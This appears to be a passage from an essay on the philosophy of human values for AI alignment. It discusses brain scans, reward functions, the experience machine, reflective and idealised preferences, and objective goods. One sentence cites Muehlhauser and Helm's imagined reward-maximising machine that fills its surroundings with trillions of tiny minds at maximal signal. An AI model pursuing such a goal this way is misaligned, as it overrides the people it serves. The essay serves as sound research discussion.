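The hardest objection is that it is difficult to test whether brain scans reveal what people value. A reader considered building a small community around its members' scans to see whether it suited them, then noticed that nothing would count as success. If people's words and behaviour are both unreliable, neither saying they are content nor choosing to stay would show that the community suits them. Checking with more scans would mean assuming that scans work. A rise in depression or suicide would show that the project had failed, but that is a very crude measure.

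Muehlhauser can still trust people's words and deeds to some extent. In the study by Morris and his colleagues, people gave fairly accurate descriptions of the considerations they had weighed. Researchers could calibrate a scan on cases like that and then use it where people's reports are less reliable. Similarly, the first makers of thermometers compared instruments with each other because they had no independent record of the true temperature. As with Bernheim's oil spill, this approach assumes that the signal means the same thing in the new cases, and researchers would still have no independent reason to trust a scan that contradicted both Alice's words and her choices.

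### Would a rewarding life be a good one?

In *AI Alignment and Human Reward*, Butlin (2021) asks which of people's many ways of valuing things an AI should learn in order to benefit them. People value things by choosing them, by desiring them or believing them good, through the brain's estimates of their value, and by being disposed to treat them as rewards. As a minimum test for each of these, Butlin proposes asking whether a life that scored highly by that standard would be good for the person living it.

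The test needs some idea of a good life, and philosophers disagree about that. Butlin borrows a list of goods that many of them accept, including pleasure, happiness, the experience of beauty, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement, the development of one's abilities, and excellence in work and play. A standard is suspect if a life can rate highly on it while lacking most of these.

Butlin applies the test to a person's inborn reward function, which he defines as her innate disposition to treat things as having certain values when she learns. The function gives positive value to food, sex and some kinds of social contact, and negative value to injury and illness. It doesn't include ice cream, books, sports or particular friends, because people have to learn to value them. In one sense, the reward function contains Alice's most fundamental values, because she learned all her other values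 from it. She would have learned different ones if she had grown up in a village without books.

A life rich in such rewards might be rather good. It would contain plenty of food, little physical suffering and, if social rewards require real friends and relatives, close relationships. Happiness would probably follow. Knowledge and achievement seem less assured, but a highly rewarded person would also acquire knowledge and skills if progress in learning is itself rewarding. Psychologists have long argued that people are motivated to learn, explore, play and reach goals for their own sake, and some researchers propose that such a reward explains part of this motivation.

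Butlin then gives three reasons for pessimism. The first is that people don't receive reward from their surroundings, as the learner in standard learning theory does. They see and taste things, and their brains have to work out how rewarding those things are. Andrew Barto, who helped develop the theory, therefore argues that the learner it describes is more like a little person inside the head, and that the rest of the brain is part of its surroundings. On that view, an electrode in the right place could give Alice an extremely rewarding life without any food or friends.

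The relation between reward and pleasure is also uncertain. If pleasure is what the brain treats as reward, any very pleasant life scores highly, even one spent in a simulation. That doesn't follow if pleasure only signals that a reward has arrived, or is one kind of reward among several.

Finally, people may not have a single reward function. Several systems in the brain learn what to value, and each may count different things as rewards. The theory may also be a poor description of how people learn and choose, as Juechems and Summerfield suggested, in which case people may have no reward function at all.

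Butlin's favourable case depends heavily on the assumption that social rewards require real friends. If Byrnes is right that the inborn circuits respond to signs such as a person turning to face us and looking pleased, a skilled actor could supply the same reward as a friend. Muehlhauser and Helm imagine an extreme case, a powerful machine whose goal is to maximise reward signals. It might fill its surroundings with trillions of tiny minds, each with its signal at the highest setting.

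What produces a person's values is also different from what she values. The baby in shard theory came to want juice, not reward. Likewise, in the example from *Reward is not the optimization target*, somebody who enjoys a pizza with friends ends up wanting pizza and company. So Alice's inborn rewards may be the most fundamental cause of her values without having any special authority over them.

### The experience machine

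In 1974 Robert Nozick imagined a machine that could give people any experience they liked. Someone inside it could believe she was writing a great novel while she floated in a tank with electrodes attached to her brain. Nozick expected most people to refuse to plug in for life, because they want to do certain things and not only to have the experience of doing them.

Butlin uses the experience machine as a second check, and is wary of any standard that would rate life inside it highly. Hedonism, the view that only pleasure is good for a person in itself, seems to rate it highly. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine*, ethics textbooks came to treat the example as showing that hedonism is plainly false, until a series of experiments in the 2010s cast doubt on the argument.

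People might refuse to enter the experience machine for reasons other than a preference for reality. They may distrust the technology, doubt that it would work or worry about leaving their families. Weijers, in *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments*, argues that the best explanation is status quo bias, an irrational preference for things to stay as they are. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick's Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* follows the philosopher Lorenzo Buscicchi in reversing the example to expose that bias. A credible source tells you that you are in an experience machine now, and you have no idea what your real life is like. Would you leave? If people preferred reality, nearly everyone should say yes, but when Felipe De Brigard put a similar question to students, about half chose to stay.

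In *Nozick’s experience machine*, Hindriks and Douven (2018) compared the machine with a pill that produces similar experiences but disrupts a person's life less. People were more willing to take the pill, so part of their resistance seems to have been to the machine itself.

These experiments make the refusals much weaker evidence against hedonism than the textbooks assumed, but they don't show that people care only about experience. Many of De Brigard's students were willing to give up the only life they knew for an unknown one because it was real. Some of those who stayed may have cared about people they had met inside. The answers also suggest that people differ. Alice may care whether her novel exists or only whether she feels like a novelist, and her friend could learn which by describing the machine to her. A hedonist would reply that if Alice wants a real novel, she is wrong about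 what is good for her. A scan of her pleasure circuits couldn't confirm that, because it is a claim about ethics.

### What a record of choices leaves out

A friend who gave up on using reward and pleasure to identify Alice's values might instead summarise her choices in a utility function. Sotala (2016) argues in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners* that this is a poor definition of human values, even for people who choose consistently, because it ignores everything that goes on inside them.

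A utility function leaves out inner conflict. In a test for young children, the child sees a tray with five treats and a tray with two, and gets whichever tray she doesn't point at. Three-year-olds often understand the rule but point at the five treats anyway, so they get two. A record of their choices would imply that they prefer two treats to five. A utility function also doesn't distinguish between things a person wants and enjoys and things she wants but doesn't enjoy, and it can't explain how her values change.

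Sotala's most interesting complaint is that knowing what people prefer, but not why, doesn't tell us what they would want in a new situation. American law traditionally held that a landowner also owned the air above the land, without limit. When aeroplanes arrived, every flight across the country became potentially a series of trespasses. Congress declared the airways public, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld the change. This seemed reasonable because landowners lost very little of what had made owning land valuable, while everyone gained the ability to fly. Someone who knew only that people preferred unlimited ownership couldn't have worked out that the change would seem reasonable.

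Sotala proposes instead that a person's values are concepts, such as friendship or safety. Each groups situations that brought her rewards in the past, and has come to feel good in itself. The good or bad feeling attached to a concept may be one way the brain stores its value estimates. Berridge's findings raise a problem for this idea, since a person can "want" things she doesn't "like". Sotala bases values on liking, because a craving without enjoyment seems closer to a compulsion than to something that matters to the person. He calls this a preliminary conjecture.

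Many people would share that intuition, but it doesn't come from brain research, and it is the step that turns a theory of motivation into a theory of values. It is also unclear what the intuition implies. In a discussion of Muehlhauser's essay *The Human’s Hidden Utility Function (Maybe)*, a reader imagined Kelly, who can't stop thinking about pickle milkshakes but would find one disgusting. A friend could tell her so, change her sense of taste until she enjoyed them, remove the craving, find her a similar drink that she would like, or let her buy one and learn from it. Knowing that she has a strong craving and would get no pleasure isn't enough for the friend to choose between these. Letting her buy one, for example, respects her control over her own life, which is neither a craving nor a pleasure.

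In the same essay, Muehlhauser considered counting only the planning system's goals. One reader worried that a world built on plans alone might not be much fun, because people may get a lot of their enjoyment from habit and instinct. Another reader, whose empathy seemed to come and go, said that strong emotional reactions had so far kept them from doing anything really ugly. They wondered whether those reactions belonged entirely to the two systems this proposal would leave out.

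But Muehlhauser expected to side with the planning system only *upon reflection*, so any authority its goals have comes from the reflection, not the planning. If a person reflected and decided to keep some of her gut reactions, they would count as her values just as much.

### Wanting to want

Harry Frankfurt gave reflection a central place in 1971. He described an addict who craves a drug but also wants not to act on the craving. If the craving wins, he takes the drug against his will, because he has sided with the desire to resist. On this view, what matters is which desires a person wants to act on, regardless of how strong they are. Alice wishes she were less drawn to the discussion site, so by this standard her friend should not count its pull among her values.

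Muehlhauser and Helm add the case of Ryan, who lost all sexual desire for his wife after a brain injury and wishes he still felt it. A brain scan could correctly show that the desire is absent, but someone who wanted to help him would try to restore it.

In 1975 Gary Watson objected that a desire about a desire is still only a desire. If Alice's wish to visit the site doesn't automatically count as one of her values, why should her wish to be rid of that wish count? She may have the second wish only because her mother used to sneer at people who spend their evenings online. She could ask whether she wants to have it, but the same question would arise about her answer.

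One solution is to ask what a person would want if she formed her wishes under better conditions. In Peter Railton's 1986 example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and longs for a glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him feel worse. If he knew everything relevant about his body and situation, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids, so that is what is good for him. Railton asks what the informed Lonnie would want *for the uninformed one*, because their needs may differ. An Alice who knew everything about writing would have no use for a beginners' course, but she might want the actual Alice to take one.

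Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the idea to all of humanity in 2004. He proposed that an advanced AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and had spent longer growing up together. It would act on these wishes where they agreed. Muehlhauser and Helm favour theories of this kind. They hope that reflection would remove contradictions within each person's preferences, leave room for moral progress and bring different people's preferences closer together. For example, two people who worship different gods might disagree less if both learned that neither god exists.

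They also admit that nobody has shown how far people's values would converge, which method of idealising them is right, or how to justify the choice. David Sobel raised a further problem in 1994. To compare two lives properly, an informed Alice would have to know what each is like from the inside. But part of living a sheltered life is not knowing the alternatives, and she can't experience that while remembering the other lives.

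Still, these theories give brain evidence its most plausible role, because they make a person's values depend on what she would want if she were better informed, and some of the missing information is about her. Suppose Alice thinks she avoids her desk because she is tired. Recordings and careful experiments suggest instead that seeing her draft sets off a fear she acquired in a humiliating writing class ten years ago. She may decide that one bad class shouldn't determine how she spends her life, and stop treating her reluctance as a sign that she doesn't care about writing. Or she may decide that the class was right about her. In both cases, she learns something about herself from the evidence and decides what it means for her.

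Alice's decision depends on the same introspection that the scan was supposed to improve on. If a scientist told her that her brain showed no real interest in fiction, she might find reasons to agree and give up writing, like the people in Johansson's experiments who later chose a face they had first rejected. The scan could then seem right even if it was wrong. The risk is smaller if the scientist presents the finding as one possibility among several, and she returns to the question over months and in different moods. But she would still have no way to check the result independently of her own mind.

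### Rewards as evidence

People often talk as if they were discovering their values, as in "I thought I wanted that job, but I tried it and it was dull". John Wentworth and David Lorell, who work on AI alignment theory, take such remarks fairly literally. They propose that the brain treats reward signals as evidence about a person's values, much as it treats sights and sounds as evidence about the world.

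"What People Really Want" gives the example of escamoles, a Mexican dish. A man tries some, enjoys the taste and concludes that he values them. Then he learns that they are ant larvae and feels disgusted. On reflection, he decides that the disgust probably comes from a built-in aversion to putting insects in his mouth, so it is weak evidence of whether this dish is worth eating.

Statisticians call this explaining away. Suppose he starts with a 20% chance that he really disvalues eating escamoles and, independently, a 50% chance that he has the insect reflex. Either would make him feel disgusted, and nothing else would. The chance that neither is true is 80% × 50% = 40%, so the chance of disgust is 60%. Once he feels disgusted, the chance that he disvalues the dish rises to 20% / 60%, or about 33%. If he then learns that he has the reflex, the chance falls back to 20%, because the reflex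 would have disgusted him whether or not he disvalued the dish.

This would explain how people can disown a strong reaction without ignoring their feelings. It also raises the question of what the evidence is evidence *of*. David Hume observed that facts about how things are don't by themselves imply anything about how they ought to be. That a brain produces a reward signal is a fact about how things are. Wentworth and Lorell describe how people get from such facts to beliefs about what is worth having, but their description doesn't show that those beliefs are true.

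In *Values Are Real Like Harry Potter*, Wentworth and Lorell argue that a person's values are real in the way a fictional character is. No boy called Harry Potter exists, but readers can learn things about him, and the books would be much harder to predict without the idea of him. Similarly, Alice's values exist to the extent that one consistent set of values summarises a large part of the reward signals in her brain. Wentworth and Lorell accept that this is an empirical claim and could be false. If the signals form no such pattern, Alice has no values to learn about.

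They use the analogy to distinguish a change in values from a change of mind about them. Pregnancy and ageing change a person's values because they alter what is rewarding to the body over long periods. A man who thinks he values power, then finds he is too squeamish to trample on anyone to get it, has changed his mind, because what he learned was true of him all along. In their view, a drug rush is neither kind of change. It is more like a fault in a television set, which gives viewers no information about the object on the screen.

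Critics asked who decides what counts as a fault. Byrnes pointed out that some people say a drug is hijacking them and others say they love it. He thinks the difference is how the person feels about the idea of *herself* pursuing the drug, which may depend on what her friends would think. Another reader raised the experience machine. Some people are horrified by it and others would happily get in, and both can interpret their own rewards consistently. Wentworth answered that estimates of hidden quantities often remain uncertain even with all the data. A physicist who knew the speed of every particle in a gas could still be unsure of its temperature. But that uncertainty is tiny, whereas the uncertainty about the experience machine covers everything the two people disagree about.

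One could say that the salt-starved rats changed from disliking salt to valuing it, or that they valued a healthy balance in their bodies all along. The method allows either description, and *What People Really Want* prefers whichever summarises the rewards more compactly. That is a reasonable rule for modelling a rat, but it is less clear why compactness should decide what matters to a person.

In *Human Values ≠ Goodness* (November 2025), Wentworth advises people to identify their values by imagining things and noticing which ones produce a feeling of yearning, which he calls "yumminess". He argues that what people call goodness is largely a set of messages about what other people should value, and that people who try to want what they think they ought to want may only make themselves miserable, as gay men have done in societies that condemn them. He adds that discarding ordinary morality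 is usually foolish, because people need others' cooperation to get most of what they want.

One commenter replied that he values helping sick friends but feels only annoyance at the thought of driving across town with their shopping. Byrnes thought "desires" would be a better word for what Wentworth describes. He also noted that values people absorb from others can feel entirely their own. A twelve-year-old who copies older girls' clothes can love them, and would be insulted to be told she was only following fashion. Wentworth agreed that once the clothes themselves produce the feeling, they are part of her values, wherever the feeling came from.

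Another commenter asked whether, under the theory, a sadist who loves torturing animals but has learned that it is wrong should torture as many as he can get away with. Wentworth replied that the sadist would have practical reasons not to, such as keeping his friends. He accepted that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do it. This is consistent, but it shows that Wentworth uses "values" to mean what drives a person, not what would justify that person's actions. *Don't use the phrase "human values"* criticizes this ambiguity and recommends specifying whether the word means what someone prefers, what they would prefer after reflection, or what is morally good.

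### Reasons instead of preferences

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that the mistake begins earlier, with the assumption that values are a kind of preference. A preference doesn't include the reasons for ranking one option above another, and without those reasons an observer can't tell how the preference should extend to new cases, as with Sotala's landowners.

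Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe values as concepts that people use to judge things, such as honesty, beauty, health or helpfulness. Applying one of these concepts both describes a thing and evaluates it, and can take a lot of thought. To judge whether an act was helpful, for example, someone has to work out what the other person was trying to do and whether the act made it easier. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues divide a decision into three stages. The person evaluates each option under several concepts, weighs the results against each other as far as she can, and then chooses. She constructs her preferences only at the middle stage, and may construct them differently on another occasion.

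Sometimes a person can't rank her options by weighing her values. Suppose she has to choose between staying in a democracy, where she risks severe poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may be unable to call either option better, yet not think them equally good. If they were equal, a small bonus for moving should lead her to move, but it might not. A reward function that gives every option one number can't represent this. Reward functions in their usual form also score each moment separately, so they have trouble representing values that stretch over time, such as keeping a promise.

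They add that researchers use the word "reward" for too many things, including what is desirable in itself, a biological learning signal, a means to something else, and a goal. An argument can therefore move from a signal in the striatum to a conclusion about what is good for a person without anyone noticing that the meaning of "reward" has changed.

If they are right, a scan of the final comparison in Alice's brain would not show most of what her friend needs to know. He would learn more by asking her why she wants to write. She might say that she wants to describe her home town honestly before it disappears. He could then see that a well-paid job writing advertisements wouldn't suit her but that making a documentary film might, even if she had never considered either.

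Alice's reasons alone don't show that honesty is one of her values, however. People who have been taken in by a false explanation also give reasons, and a psychopath can apply the concept of kindness correctly without caring about kindness. Her friend also needs some evidence that honesty motivates her and isn't just a concept she understands. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues claim that values aren't *only* preferences, which is easier to defend than the stronger claim that motivation is irrelevant to values.

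They conclude that AI systems should follow standards suited to their role, such as those of a good assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. This makes part of the problem political rather than psychological. In summarising a paper on AI and values, Google DeepMind (2020) came to the related conclusion that technical work alone can't settle which values to build into a system.

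### Goods that nobody has to want

All these views, except perhaps hedonism, connect what is good for Alice to something she wants, would want or cares about. Many philosophers reject that connection. According to objective list theories, things such as friendship, knowledge and achievement are good for a person whether or not she wants them. Butlin took his list of goods from philosophers who discuss these theories, but used it only as a rough test.

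John Rawls described an intelligent man whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass in parks and on lawns. Rawls accepted that if the man knew all about other ways to live, had thought hard about them and still preferred to count grass, then counting grass would be his good. People who think his life lacks something, even though he doesn't want it, are drawn to the objective view. They think that even a complete and accurate account of his desires wouldn't settle whether his life was going well.

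Railton objected that it would be intolerably alienating to call something good for a person if it could never appeal to her, however rational and well informed she was. A defender of the list can answer that the goods on it nearly always appeal to people who get to know them. That makes the problem rare in practice, but the objection still applies to the grass counter. It is also unclear how anyone knows what belongs on the list. Philosophers rely on judgements about cases, and evolution and upbringing have shaped those judgements as they have shaped desires.

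Something can be good for the person who wants it without being right. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, doubt that AI should aim to satisfy human preferences at all, and point out that some humans are sociopaths and sadists. Knowing exactly what a sadist wants on reflection wouldn't give anyone a reason to provide it.

If the objective view were true, brain research couldn't show that friendship belongs on the list of goods, but it could still help someone regain it. For example, it might show that a depressed woman who has stopped seeing her friends would enjoy their company once they arrived.

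In Alice's case the theories may agree in practice. Writing a novel would be an achievement, she says she wants to do it, and she wishes she were less drawn to the site. The theories would disagree if she learned everything relevant, thought it over for a year, and calmly decided that she preferred reading comments. Railton would then have to accept that spending her evenings that way was good for her. Someone who believes in objective goods could think she was wasting her talent, but also that her friend should leave her alone because it is her life.
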